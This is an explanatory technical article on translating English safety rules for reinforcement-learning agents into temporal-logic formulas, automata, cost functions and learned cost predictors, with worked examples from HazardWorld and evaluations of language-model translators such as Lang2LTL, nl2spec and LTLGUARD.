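# Translating natural-language safety rules into temporal logic or cost functions for reinforcement-learning agents

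## Safety rules, costs and temporal logic: the basics

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. People tend to write safety rules for such an agent in English. A safety rule is a sentence that states what the agent must not do, separately from the task that earns it reward. One example is "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass", from the HazardWorld benchmark that Yang, Hu and colleagues presented in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2020).

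A training algorithm cannot use the sentence as it stands, because the algorithm works by comparing numbers and the sentence supplies none. Somebody first has to settle what counts as water, what counts as walking on it, and how long "after" lasts. Yang and colleagues saw this as a barrier to wider use, since safe-learning algorithms expected constraints in mathematical or logical form and few people can write them. They gave the example of "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water", which in mathematical form becomes roughly:

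Σₜ [lava at step t] × [no water before step t] = 0

Each bracket equals 1 when its contents are true and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the steps the agent spends on lava before it has touched water, and the rule requires that count to be zero. The owner of a household robot could easily state this rule in words but would probably not come up with the sum.

### Policies, costs and budgets

At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a position in a grid, and chooses an action. A policy maps what the agent perceives to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and training changes the policy. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

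To bring in safety, researchers usually add a second number beside the reward. A cost function gives a positive number when the agent breaks a rule and zero otherwise. The standard framework for learning with both numbers is the constrained Markov decision process. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple form of it, in which the aim is to find the policy π that solves this problem:

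maximise E[r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)] subject to E[c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(sₙ, aₙ)] ≤ κ

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward function, c is the cost function and n is the length of the episode. E is the average over the episodes that π produces, which can vary because the environment and the policy may both involve chance. The threshold κ, or budget, is the maximum expected total cost allowed for the trained policy.

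A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks the rule. Yang and colleagues warn that large penalties can destabilise training and produce an agent that does not move at all. With a separate budget, the designer does not have to decide how much reward to subtract for a violation.

The budget limits only the average cost, though. If each violation costs 1 and κ is 0.1, a policy can stay within budget by breaking the rule once in every ten episodes, or ten times in one episode out of a hundred. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes stricter versions, including one in which the total cost must stay under the threshold with probability 1. It also states that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of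 0.1 on unsafe steps therefore guarantees that an episode has at most a one-in-ten chance of containing any.

Many studies discount future costs, which weakens that guarantee. They multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, for some γ just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts about 37% as much as one at step 0.

The grass-and-water rule poses another difficulty because the cost c(sₜ, aₜ) depends only on the current state and action. Two agents can reach the same water tile by different routes, and only the one that crossed grass has broken the rule. "Markov" in the framework's name refers to this lack of memory, so the state has to include a record of whether the agent has already touched grass. An automaton, a small machine that processes the episode step by step, can keep that record.

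### Propositions and traces

Temporal logic gives a compact way to write rules that depend on order. Its formulas are built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent is on water". A labelling function, as defined in *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026), maps each state to the set of propositions that are true there. If the only propositions are grass, water and goal, the set for a plain tile is empty. Applying the labelling function to every state in an episode produces a trace, which records in order the propositions that are true at each step.

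In a grid world, the labelling function can be a few lines of code that look up the tile type. A robot with a camera needs a trained detector, and detectors make mistakes. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, observe that research on learning reward machines (automata that output rewards) tends to assume noise-free detectors, which are hard to obtain in practice.

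### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about traces. It adds temporal operators to the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). Five temporal operators cover most safety rules.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬lava: the agent never steps on lava |
| F φ | φ holds now or at some later step | F goal: the agent reaches the goal sooner or later |
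| X φ | φ holds at the next step | X grass: the agent is on grass one step from now |
| φ U ψ | φ holds at every step until ψ does, and ψ must happen | ¬lava U water: the agent reaches water and avoids lava until then |
| φ W ψ | φ holds until ψ does, but ψ need not happen | ¬lava W water: the agent avoids lava unless it has reached water |

U ("until") and W ("weak until") are easy to confuse. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) relates them as φ W ψ ≡ (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, so φ W ψ is also true when φ holds forever. The difference matters for the rule "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". An agent that never touches lava or water obeys this rule, and its trace satisfies ¬lava W water. But the trace violates ¬lava U water, because that formula requires the agent to visit water eventually, which the rule does not.

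The grass-and-water rule becomes

G(grass → G ¬water)

or, in words: at every step, if the agent is on grass, then from that step on it is never on water. This takes "after" to mean at any later point in the episode, and that reading is the intended rule for the example, the standard by which a translation is right or wrong.

In an example episode of six steps, the agent crosses plain ground, grass, plain ground, water, and water again, then reaches the goal. We can evaluate the formula by hand, starting with the innermost part and working outwards.

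| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | plain | grass | plain | water | water | goal |
| ¬water | true | true | true | false | false | true |
| G ¬water | false | false | false | false | false | true |
| grass → G ¬water | true | false | true | true | true | true |

In the third row, G ¬water is true at a step only if there is no water from that step to the end, which is the case only at step 6. The last row is an "if … then" statement, which counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so it is true at every step without grass. It is false at step 2, which has grass with water still to come. The outer G requires the last row to be true at every step, so the trace breaks the rule.

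The formula's truth depends on the order of the tiles. If the agent visits the same tiles in the order plain, water, water, grass, plain, goal, the formula is true because no water follows the grass.

### Prohibitions and obligations

The table places the failure at step 2, but an observer watching the episode live would see nothing wrong until step 4, because walking on grass is allowed. Once the agent steps on water, no later behaviour can repair the trace. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on monitoring systems while they run, uses this feature to define a safety property as one where every infinite trace that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which violation is certain. Prohibitions such as G ¬lava and the grass-and-water rule are safety properties.

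An obligation such as F goal behaves the other way round. Five steps into the example, the agent has not reached the goal, but it may still do so, and at step 6 it does. The obligation is permanently satisfied once the agent reaches the goal, and until then it is neither satisfied nor violated.

Monitors therefore often give one of three verdicts, true, false or undecided. On the example, the verdict for the grass-and-water rule is undecided for three steps and false from the fourth, while the verdict for F goal is undecided for five steps and true at the sixth. Bollig proves that a verdict of true or false never changes afterwards. The verdict for a prohibition like the grass-and-water rule can never be true while the agent is still moving, because the agent could break the rule on a later step.

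Reinforcement-learning episodes end, so Brindise and colleagues use a version of LTL for finite traces, in which the last step settles any requirement still open. In their example, an agent has to collect two keys. After it picks up the first, the requirement for the second stays "open" while the episode runs. If the episode stops there, the requirement has failed, but the failure may be due more to the time limit than to the agent. If the six-step episode had stopped after five steps, F goal would have been false, while the grass-and-water rule would have been violated either way.

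Some formulas mix the two kinds. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) discusses G(request → F answer), which requires every request to eventually get an answer, as a property that no finite stretch of behaviour can confirm or refute. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a driving formula of the same shape, G(intersection → F green), which requires that entering an intersection is eventually followed by a green light. A car that runs a red light satisfies this formula if some light turns green later, so the formula doesn't work as a ban on running red lights.

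The distinction also affects training. When an agent breaks a prohibition, the designer can attach a cost to the step where it happened. No single step marks the failure to meet an obligation, so Zhang and colleagues keep the cost of a goal-type requirement raised until the agent meets it.

### From the sentence to the trained agent

The whole route has four stages, and each can be followed on the grass-and-water rule.

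| Stage | Result for the example | Where errors arise |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence to formula | G(grass → G ¬water) | Translation error: the formula has the wrong logic |
| Terms to environment | A labelling function for grass and water | Translation error: a term picks out the wrong object, or detection is faulty |
| Formal rule to training signal | A positive cost for water after grass | Earlier translation errors pass into the cost |
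| Training signal to policy | An agent trained under a budget | Execution error: the agent breaks a correctly translated rule |

Published systems often cover only part of this route. In *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023), Liu, Yang and colleagues describe Lang2LTL, which uses language models to turn an English command of the form "Go to A, but only after visiting B" into F(A) ∧ (¬A U B). It then links A and B to places on a map and passes the result to an automated planner. Zhang and colleagues start with rules already in LTL. Their method converts each formula into an automaton that tracks the episode and assigns a cost to each violation, then trains a policy to earn reward within the cost budget.

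A translation error is a difference between the intended rule and the formal rule as it operates in the environment. It can be a formula error, where the logic is wrong, or a grounding error, where the logic is right but a word such as "water" is linked to the wrong thing or the detector fails. An execution error occurs when the trained agent violates a rule that the designer translated correctly. An agent can stay within budget and still make execution errors, because any budget above zero allows some violations.

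An execution error and a detector error can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent walks the six-step trace. If the formula and the labels are right, the cost turns positive at step 4, and the designer can see that the agent has made an execution error. Now suppose the detector mistakes shallow water for plain ground. The recorded trace is plain, grass, plain, plain, plain, goal, and the total cost is zero. The agent has still walked through water after grass, but nothing in the training signal discourages it, which makes this a silent safety failure. Further training may well correct the execution error, but it will not correct the detector, because the recorded cost is already zero.

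A designer can also give the policy the sentence itself, along with the agent's observations, instead of translating it into a formula. Yang and colleagues did this in a comparison model called Constraint-Fusion. Such a policy has no separate version of the rule for a person to inspect, so when the agent walks into the water, it is hard to tell whether it misread the sentence or understood it and chose the wrong actions.

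## Deciding what the rule means and what to translate it into

An English safety rule often has several reasonable readings, each with its own formula. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse et al., 2026) counts a translation as correct when it is equivalent to the formula the user intended, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both. Someone therefore has to decide what the intended formula is before a translation can be judged. The rules in HazardWorld raise at least four questions of interpretation, and for each one a short trace satisfies one reading and violates another.

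| Question | One reading | Another reading | Trace that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does "no lava before water" oblige the agent to visit water? | Yes: ¬lava U water | No: ¬lava W water | plain, plain, goal: breaks the U formula, satisfies the W formula |
| Does "no water after grass" cover the next step or all later steps? | Next step: G(grass → ¬X water) | All later steps: G(grass → G ¬water) | grass, plain, water: satisfies the next-step formula, breaks the other |
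| Does the grass rule lapse when the episode ends? | Yes: G(grass → (¬water W reset)) | No: G(grass → G ¬water) | grass, plain, reset, water: satisfies the formula with reset, breaks the other |
| Does "lava at most once" count entries or time steps? | Entries: ¬F(lava ∧ F(¬lava ∧ F lava)) | Time steps: ¬F(lava ∧ X F lava) | plain, lava, lava, plain: satisfies the entries formula, breaks the other |

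In the third row, the trace joins two episodes end to end, and "reset" is true on the first step of each new episode. The last row uses a limit of one instead of five to keep the formulas short.

### "Before" and the duty to visit water

Yang and colleagues' sum for the lava rule is zero for an agent that visits neither lava nor water, so they intended weak until. Published formulas often use strong until for similar sentences. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), a catalogue of ready-made formulas for common robot instructions, has a pattern for "if the robot enters one place, it should not have visited another before". The sentence doesn't require the robot to enter the first place, but the catalogue's formula, (¬l₁) U p, requires that entry (p) to happen.

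NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which turns structured English into temporal logic, uses weak until. In *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) explain that this suits a spacecraft that must keep trying to reconnect until its link returns, because strong until would also require the link to return eventually, which may be impossible.

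For task commands, the choice between strong until (U) and weak until (W) often makes no difference. In Lang2LTL's formula F(A) ∧ (¬A U B), replacing U with W leaves the meaning unchanged, because F(A) already requires the agent to reach A, and it cannot reach A before B. A safety rule has no F(A) part, so a translator that carries strong until over from task commands adds a requirement nobody stated. An agent trained on the result would incur a cost for staying away from both lava and water.

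A human reviewer may miss the mistake. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, reports that some participants confused U with W and suggests that even experienced users may do so.

### "After" and the end of the episode

Yang and colleagues paid crowd workers to write the HazardWorld sentences. For rules about order, they told the workers that touching a "trigger block" makes another type of block dangerous, and didn't mention the danger ending. That supports reading "after" as "for the rest of the episode". In ordinary speech, "after" can cover a much shorter period, as in "don't swim after eating", which stops applying within hours.

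Small details of the formula matter even when the rule's meaning is settled. One HazardWorld sentence reads "Avoid lava since you can only walk on it once." Lava is both the trigger and the hazard, and putting it in both places in the grass-and-water formula gives G(lava → G ¬lava). This formula bans even the first visit because G includes the present step. The time-step formula in the table's last row avoids this problem by using X, which starts the check one step later.

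Specialists can make the same mistake. Etumi and colleagues formalise a keep-out zone as G(a → ¬l), where a is an action and l a forbidden area. They describe this as stricter than G(a → G ¬l), but it is weaker under the usual definition of G. For example, if a robot that must not film in a cabin films elsewhere, switches its camera off and then enters the cabin, it satisfies G(filming → ¬cabin) but violates G(filming → G ¬cabin).

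Whether a rule lapses at the end of an episode depends on why the episode ended. HazardWorld generates a new map and draws a new rule for every episode, so nothing carries over. But a household robot's episode may end only because its battery is low, and its wheels are still muddy when the next one starts. The designer then has to carry the record of past events into the next episode.

The end of the episode also creates a problem for X. In the usual finite-trace version of LTL, X φ is true only if there is a next step. Under G(grass → X ¬water), an agent would therefore break the rule merely by ending its episode on grass, so the table uses G(grass → ¬X water) instead. For "before", Brindise and colleagues show that U and W differ only in how they treat the final step.

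### What "five times" counts

HazardWorld includes a rule that allows the agent to walk on lava up to five times because it has special shoes. Suppose the agent crosses three adjacent lava tiles and spends one extra time step turning while on the middle tile. It has entered the lava area once, moved onto lava three times and spent four time steps there. Yang and colleagues' model counts moves, adding one whenever the agent moves forward onto a tile that the model has marked as hazardous. If heat ruins the shoes, time steps would be the better measure. The rule does not specify which to count, so the designer has to decide or ask whoever wrote it.

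### Three kinds of rule in logic and automata

Yang and colleagues sort their rules into three kinds. Budgetary rules limit how often the agent may visit something, relational rules set a minimum distance from it, and sequential rules make something dangerous after a given event. A designer can translate any of them into an LTL formula, an automaton, cost code or the output of a learned cost predictor, but some kinds fit some targets better than others.

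LTL suits sequential rules, which usually take one short line. It can express budgetary rules too, at the price of one more nested layer for each permitted visit. "At most two time steps on lava" is already

¬F(lava ∧ X F(lava ∧ X F lava))

and a limit of five needs six mentions of lava.

An automaton handles counting more neatly. For the grass-and-water rule, it needs three states: no grass yet, grass seen, and rule broken. For "at most five time steps on lava", it needs seven, one for each count from zero to five and one for a violation. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls LTL declarative because a formula specifies what should happen, and calls reward machines (automata that output rewards) procedural because they specify how to reward the agent. It adds that reward machines are less expressive because they cannot capture properties of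 infinite sequences. This matters little for safety rules in episodes that end.

### Distances and durations

Relational rules depend on numbers, while LTL works with propositions that are either true or false. To translate "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them", a designer can define a proposition near_water in the labelling function and write G ¬near_water. The number two is then in the labelling code, so someone who reviews only the formula will not see it. Such numbers are easy to get wrong by one. The water rule forbids a distance of exactly two, but another HazardWorld rule, to stay "at least" three away from grass, permits exactly three.

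Signal temporal logic (STL) compares measured quantities with thresholds directly in the formula and can attach time limits to its operators. If d is the distance to the nearest water, the rule becomes G(d > 2).

Time limits are useful for rules such as "Don't stay in the gas area for more than 5 minutes", an example from Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*. In STL, with time in seconds, this is

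G F[0,300] ¬gas

or, in words: at every moment, the agent will be outside the gas at some point within the next 300 seconds. Plain LTL with one step per second would need hundreds of nested X operators. The experts whom Etumi and colleagues interviewed raised a similar case, a robot that may enter a forbidden zone for a short, tolerable time. Neither standard LTL nor the current version of FRET can express that kind of real-time limit.

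The STL formula limits each unbroken stay. In the full sentence, the reason for the rule is that the agent's gas mask will fail. A mask may wear out with total exposure, in which case two four-minute stays would satisfy the formula but break the intended rule. Standard STL has no operator that adds up separate stays, so a few lines of code with a timer are a better fit.

Language models can also translate into STL. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoTAMP, which translates a task description into STL and passes the formula to a planner. AutoTAMP outperformed language models that planned directly on two-dimensional tasks with geometric and timing constraints.

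### Cost code and learned predictors

Code can express all three kinds of rule, and others too. Dong and colleagues add "mathematical" rules, in which the agent starts with 25 health points, loses 3 on grass and 2 on lava, regains 1 in water, and must not die. Code can track health with a single variable, while an automaton would need a state for every possible number of health points. If water can raise the total without limit, no finite automaton can cover episodes of every length.

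Translating rules into code takes labour and makes the translations harder to check. Dong and colleagues wrote a checking function by hand for each of their more than 200 rules. A tool can decide automatically whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, and Schön and colleagues used one called Spot to score their translations. No procedure can do this for every pair of programs, so a designer mostly has to run the code on example traces and check the results. Code can also be longer than logic. Cohen and colleagues point out that "Avoid the red room" is a short LTL formula but may need a much longer Python program unless an "avoid" function already exists.

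A learned cost predictor takes the sentence and the agent's observations and outputs a cost, without producing a formula. It needs labelled examples. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on the correct map of forbidden tiles for each observation and the correct limit for each sentence, which they computed from the true cost function. The predictor therefore saves no work on the training rules and is useful only for sentences it has not seen. Dong and colleagues trained on pairs of an episode and a sentence that the episode violates, which they generated from templates.

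Before training an agent, a designer can measure such a predictor's accuracy on held-out examples but cannot read the rule it has learned. Dong and colleagues' predictor, which processed the text with the 2018 language model BERT, caught 98% of violations in their test, but about one in five of its alarms was false. Yang and colleagues' predictor is somewhat easier to inspect because it marks the tiles it classifies as forbidden, which a person can check one observation at a time.

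| | LTL formula | Automaton or reward machine | Cost code | Learned cost predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgetary rules | Possible, but long | Easy: one state per count | Easy: a counter | Depends on the training examples |
| Relational rules | Needs a proposition such as near_water, or STL | Needs a proposition such as near_water | Easy: a numerical comparison | Depends on the training examples |
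| Sequential rules | Easy: usually one line | Easy: a few states | Needs variables that record past events | Needs a memory of the episode |
| Can a person read it? | Yes, with training in logic | Yes, if it is small | Yes, if they can program | No, though some outputs are open to inspection |
| Labelled data for the rule | None if a person writes it | None if a person writes it | None if a person writes it | Episodes or observations with correct costs |
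| Checks before training | Equivalence with another formula; example traces | Equivalence with another automaton; example traces | Example traces | Accuracy on held-out examples |

LTL is the natural choice for a rule such as "no water after grass" because the formula is short and a tool can compare it with alternatives. Code or STL is usually clearer for limits, distances and running totals. A learned predictor makes most sense when users will keep supplying new sentences and nobody can check each translation by hand.

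### Why an average budget is weaker than "never"

Choosing a target does not settle how strictly training will enforce the rule, because the budget κ limits only the average cost per episode. Suppose a rule allows at most five moves onto lava per episode, and the designer gives each move a cost of 1 and sets κ = 5. A policy that moves onto lava ten times in half of its episodes and never in the others has an average cost of 5, so it stays within budget despite breaking the rule half the time. Yang and colleagues score agents by how far the average cost exceeds the limit, so this policy would get a perfect score of zero. They say they minimise violations only in expectation and leave zero violations to future work.

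The designer can avoid this by attaching the cost to the violation instead of to each visit. Dong and colleagues end the episode with a cost of 1 as soon as the agent breaks its rule, so the average cost is the probability that an episode contains a violation. Their safest agents in the HazardWorld grid had an average cost of 0.28, meaning they broke their rule in 28% of episodes.

Averaging over time steps can hide even more. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a strict safety requirement with one on the average probability of being in a safe state, and notes that meeting the average requirement is necessary but not sufficient for safety. An agent that touches lava on exactly one step of every 100-step episode is safe on 99% of steps but breaks the rule "never touch lava" in every episode.

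If the designer can accept a small probability δ of violation, a suitable cost can enforce that limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, in an episode of T+1 steps. Without discounting, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so keeping the average total at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ. By the bound from Wachi and colleagues, the probability of any unsafe step is then also at most δ.

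This condition is stricter than necessary. A policy that enters lava in 1% of episodes and stays there for 50 steps each time averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode. It fails the condition for δ = 0.05, although only 1% of its episodes contain a violation.

A rule that says "never" translates into a cost budget of zero. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a cost whose total over an episode is zero exactly when no state breaks the rule. If costs cannot be negative, an average total of zero means that violations have probability zero. But the paper's algorithm ensures safety only once training has converged, and the agent may break the rule many times before then. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the harder problem of satisfying the constraint with probability 1 during training as well.

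Testing cannot fully confirm that a policy never breaks its rule. A policy that breaks its rule in 3% of episodes still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 test episodes without a violation.

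## Translating the sentence into a formula

Once a designer has settled what a safety rule means, someone has to write it as a formula. Researchers have tried to automate this with language models, programs that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many of their systems split the task into two parts. The logic of "never go to one place after visiting another" is the same for any two places, so a model can learn it from sentences with placeholders such as A and B. The model outputs a lifted formula, which has placeholders instead of names. A separate step, called grounding, links each placeholder to a specific thing or event in the environment.

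### A prohibition in Lang2LTL

Lang2LTL follows this plan. One of the example commands that Liu and colleagues list is "never go to Commercial building on 5th Avenue, once you go to Cafe Metro". It has the same structure as the grass-and-water rule, with the café in place of grass and the building in place of water. The command goes through four steps:

1. GPT-4, prompted with instructions and examples, copies out the phrases that refer to places: "Commercial building on 5th Avenue" and "Cafe Metro".
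2. The system matches each phrase to a landmark in a map database, whose entries hold details such as names, addresses and types of business.
3. It replaces the phrases with placeholders, giving "never go to A, once you go to B". A smaller language model translates this into the lifted formula G(B → X G ¬A).
4. The system puts the landmarks back in: G(cafe_metro → X G ¬commercial_building).

The X starts the ban one step after the visit to the café. On an endless trace, the formula means the same as G(B → G ¬A), because the robot cannot be in both places at once. On a finite trace, a robot that ends its episode at the café violates the formula, because of the problem with X described earlier.

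The matching in step 2 relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. For a phrase with embedding u and a map entry with embedding v, the system computes the cosine similarity

(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Real embeddings are long, but two numbers are enough to show the calculation. If "Cafe Metro" has the embedding (1, 2), the café's entry (2, 3) and a bank's entry (3, 1), the similarities are about 0.99 and 0.71, so the system picks the café.

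The system always picks the landmark that best matches the description, even if the right one is missing from the map. When two landmarks have the same description, such as two branches of Starbucks, it chooses one at random. Either branch may be fine if the robot is fetching coffee, but if the rule is to stay out of Starbucks, the robot will avoid one branch and may still enter the other.

Step 1 can also lose part of a rule. Liu and colleagues list ten commands with spatial relations, and GPT-4 picked out the phrases correctly in only five. In one failure, it shortened "entrance of Wells Fargo" to "Wells Fargo", which would turn a rule about the entrance into one about the whole bank.

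### The rules Lang2LTL learned

The translation model learned from a fixed set of formula patterns, four of which are prohibitions. Most of the patterns are adapted from the catalogue in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*.

| Pattern | Example command | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Global avoidance | "make sure to never reach either Citibank, or Seybolt Park" | G ¬a ∧ G ¬b |
| Past avoidance | "avoid visiting IES Test Prep school, till you observe bookstore on Elizabeth Street" | ¬a W b |
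| Future avoidance | The Cafe Metro command above | G(a → X G ¬b) |
| Upper restricted avoidance | "go to Cocktail bar, at most twice" | For "at most once": ¬F(a ∧ (a U (¬a ∧ (¬a U F a)))) |

These patterns resolve some ambiguities in advance. Past avoidance uses weak until, so it does not require the robot to find the bookstore. The "at most" pattern counts separate visits, not time steps.

Liu and colleagues built 47 formula templates from 15 patterns by varying the number of places from one to five. They collected 1,156 English commands for these templates, then swapped the placeholders around to expand the data to 2,125 distinct formulas and 49,655 sentences. They used this data to fine-tune (further train) T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters.

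The test of the whole system used 100 lifted sentences for each of 21 cities on OpenStreetMap, a public map database, with the placeholders filled by descriptions of real landmarks. GPT-4 wrote these descriptions and later had to find them in the commands, which may have made the test easier than one with phrases written by people.

### How the errors combine

Averaged over the cities, the system recognised phrases with 98.01% accuracy and matched them to landmarks with 98.20% accuracy, but it translated only 81.83% of commands correctly. Some of the loss comes from the translation step. How much depends on whether the two module scores are per phrase or per command, which Liu and colleagues do not specify. In their appendix, they plot recognition accuracy against the number of phrases in a command, which suggests a score per command, but they plot matching accuracy against the length of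 a phrase, which suggests a score per phrase.

The difference matters because the formulas contain 3.79 propositions on average. If each match has a 98.2% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all four matches in a four-phrase command are right is 0.982⁴ ≈ 93%. The table works out each possibility for a four-phrase command, and its last column gives the accuracy the translation step would need for the whole system to reach 81.83%.

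| What the module scores count | Chance that every phrase is found and matched | Translation accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both count commands | 96.2% | 85.0% |
| Recognition counts commands, matching counts phrases | 91.1% | 89.8% |
| Both count phrases | 85.8% | 95.4% |

A better translation model would help most under the first reading, where the logic is the main source of error. It would barely help under the last, where most errors come from referring to the wrong place. Under either reading, a module's 98% score is weak evidence that a rule naming several places will be translated correctly, since one wrong place makes the whole rule wrong.

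### Unfamiliar rules and wording

Liu and colleagues tested the translation step on three kinds of unfamiliar input: new wordings of known formulas, known templates with a new number of places, and templates missing from the training data. The fine-tuned models did best on new wordings but lost the most accuracy on the other two tests. When the template was missing from the training data, only GPT-3 and GPT-4, which had a few examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, achieved meaningful accuracy. They succeeded mainly on short formulas and on formulas that shared parts with the examples. In a later robot trial, the system handled "at least five times" but failed on "at least six times".

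The most common error of the fine-tuned models was a valid formula that matched none of the known templates. Sometimes they chose the right template but put the placeholders in the wrong positions. In the café example, that would give

G(commercial_building → X G ¬cafe_metro)

which bans the café after the building and allows the route that the user wanted to forbid. A syntax check would accept this formula.

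Accuracy also fell on datasets from other research groups. Without further training, Lang2LTL correctly translated 49.40% of commands that crowd workers had written about places on OpenStreetMap, and 78.28% of those in CleanUp World, an indoor dataset. An older model trained on CleanUp World reached 95.51%. These results are for 2023 models, but they suggest that designers should test a translator on the kind of sentences its users will write.

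### Correcting a translation in parts

Users may find a wrong formula hard to repair. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) lets them correct it piece by piece. The tool prompts a language model to produce the formula along with sub-translations, each of which pairs a phrase from the sentence with a fragment of logic. The user can add, edit or delete these pairs, and the tool puts the revised pairs into the next prompt. It also queries the model several times, shows how often the answers agree, and lists the alternatives in a menu.

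In one example, the model translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b), which requires both a and b to hold at every step. When the user changed the translation of the fragment "b holds as well" to "→ b", the tool returned the correct formula, G(a → b). The same mistake in the rule "whenever you are on grass, keep your blades off" would require a robot mower to stay on the grass forever with its blades off.

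Sub-translations also help with ambiguity. An expert wrote "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps" and meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires b now or one step later. The model produced G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. After the user corrected the sub-translation of "in the next two steps", the model produced the intended formula.

Cosler and colleagues built their test set by asking five experts for sentences they thought would be difficult for a neural translator. The set has 36 sentences, each paired with its intended formula. Using OpenAI's Codex, a 2022 model trained on program code, the tool translated 16 sentences (44.4%) correctly at the first attempt. With up to three rounds of editing, the total rose to 31 (86.11%).

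The researchers made these edits themselves and could compare each result with the expert's formula, so the higher score shows that a knowledgeable person can steer the model to the right answer. It doesn't measure how often a household robot's owner would notice that the first answer was wrong.

One of the five sentences that Codex still had not translated correctly after three rounds was "Once a happened, b won't happen again". Its formula is G(a → X G ¬b), the same as Lang2LTL's future-avoidance pattern and almost the same as the grass-and-water rule. This is one of the most common forms of safety rule.

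People can also overlook errors in a formula they have approved. Cosler and colleagues present the following as a correct translation of a sentence which says that, globally, two grants do not hold together until it is allowed:

G((¬(g0 ∧ g1)) U a)

Here g0 and g1 are the two grants, and a means "it is allowed". The formula uses strong until inside G, so at every step, permission must hold then or later. The original sentence does not imply that permission will ever be given, but the formula requires it infinitely often. Weak until would remove this requirement.

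The tool takes the propositions as given. The experts wrote their sentences with the letters a to e, so the scores measure only whether the model gets the logic right. A user can tell the tool to write "process 0 terminates" as t_p0, but the tool doesn't check what t_p0 detects in a real system.

### Training on a wider range of sentences

In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the logic by training on more varied lifted data. They generated random formulas in signal temporal logic and had GPT-3 describe them in English, then annotators spent about 150 hours correcting the pairs. Together with data from earlier work on robot navigation and circuits, this gave about 28,000 lifted pairs. A fine-tuned T5-large model correctly translated 97.52% of the held-out GPT-3-assisted sentences, but only 90.12% of instructions written by volunteers. When GPT-3 found the propositions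 and T5 supplied the logic, the combined system exceeded 95% in each of three domains, although some of the lifted sentences from two of them had been in the training data. GPT-4, translating in a single step, averaged 77.7% in a small comparison. Accuracy was about 72% when the training formulas placed symbols before their arguments and 97.52% when they used words in their usual order, such as "prop_1 imply prop_2".

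### Valid syntax and correct meaning

Language models sometimes produce formulas with syntax errors, such as an unclosed bracket. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents many of these errors during generation. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A separate program then blocks the tokens that could not continue a valid formula, and the next token comes from those that remain.

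Suppose the model has written "G(grass →". The grammar rules out a closing bracket or another arrow next, but it allows both G and F without favoring either. The model can therefore finish with G(grass → G ¬water), which is the intended rule, or with G(grass → F ¬water), which only requires the agent to be off the water at some later point.

Retrieved examples can help with that choice. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) combines them with constrained decoding to improve small models that can run on a local computer. The system stores 137 lifted pairs of sentences and formulas. For each new sentence, it finds the stored sentences with the most similar embeddings and adds those pairs to the prompt. A parser then checks the output's syntax and sends any error message back to the model for another attempt.

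The researchers switched these components on and off in a test with 70 sentences, many of them safety requirements. They counted a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to the expected one. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Components | Valid syntax | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Grammar in the prompt, constrained decoding | 15.7% | 5.7% |
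| Grammar in the prompt, constrained decoding, parser feedback | 42.8% | 7.1% |
| Grammar in the prompt, constrained decoding, retrieved examples | 87.1% | 38.5% |
| Constrained decoding, retrieved examples, parser feedback | 78.5% | 40.0% |
| All four | 92.8% | 38.5% |

Constrained decoding with parser feedback raised the number of valid formulas from 7 to 30 out of 70, but the number of correct ones stayed at 5. Most of the increase in correct formulas came with the retrieved examples. With all four components, 65 formulas were valid but only 27 were correct, so more than half of the valid ones expressed the wrong rule.

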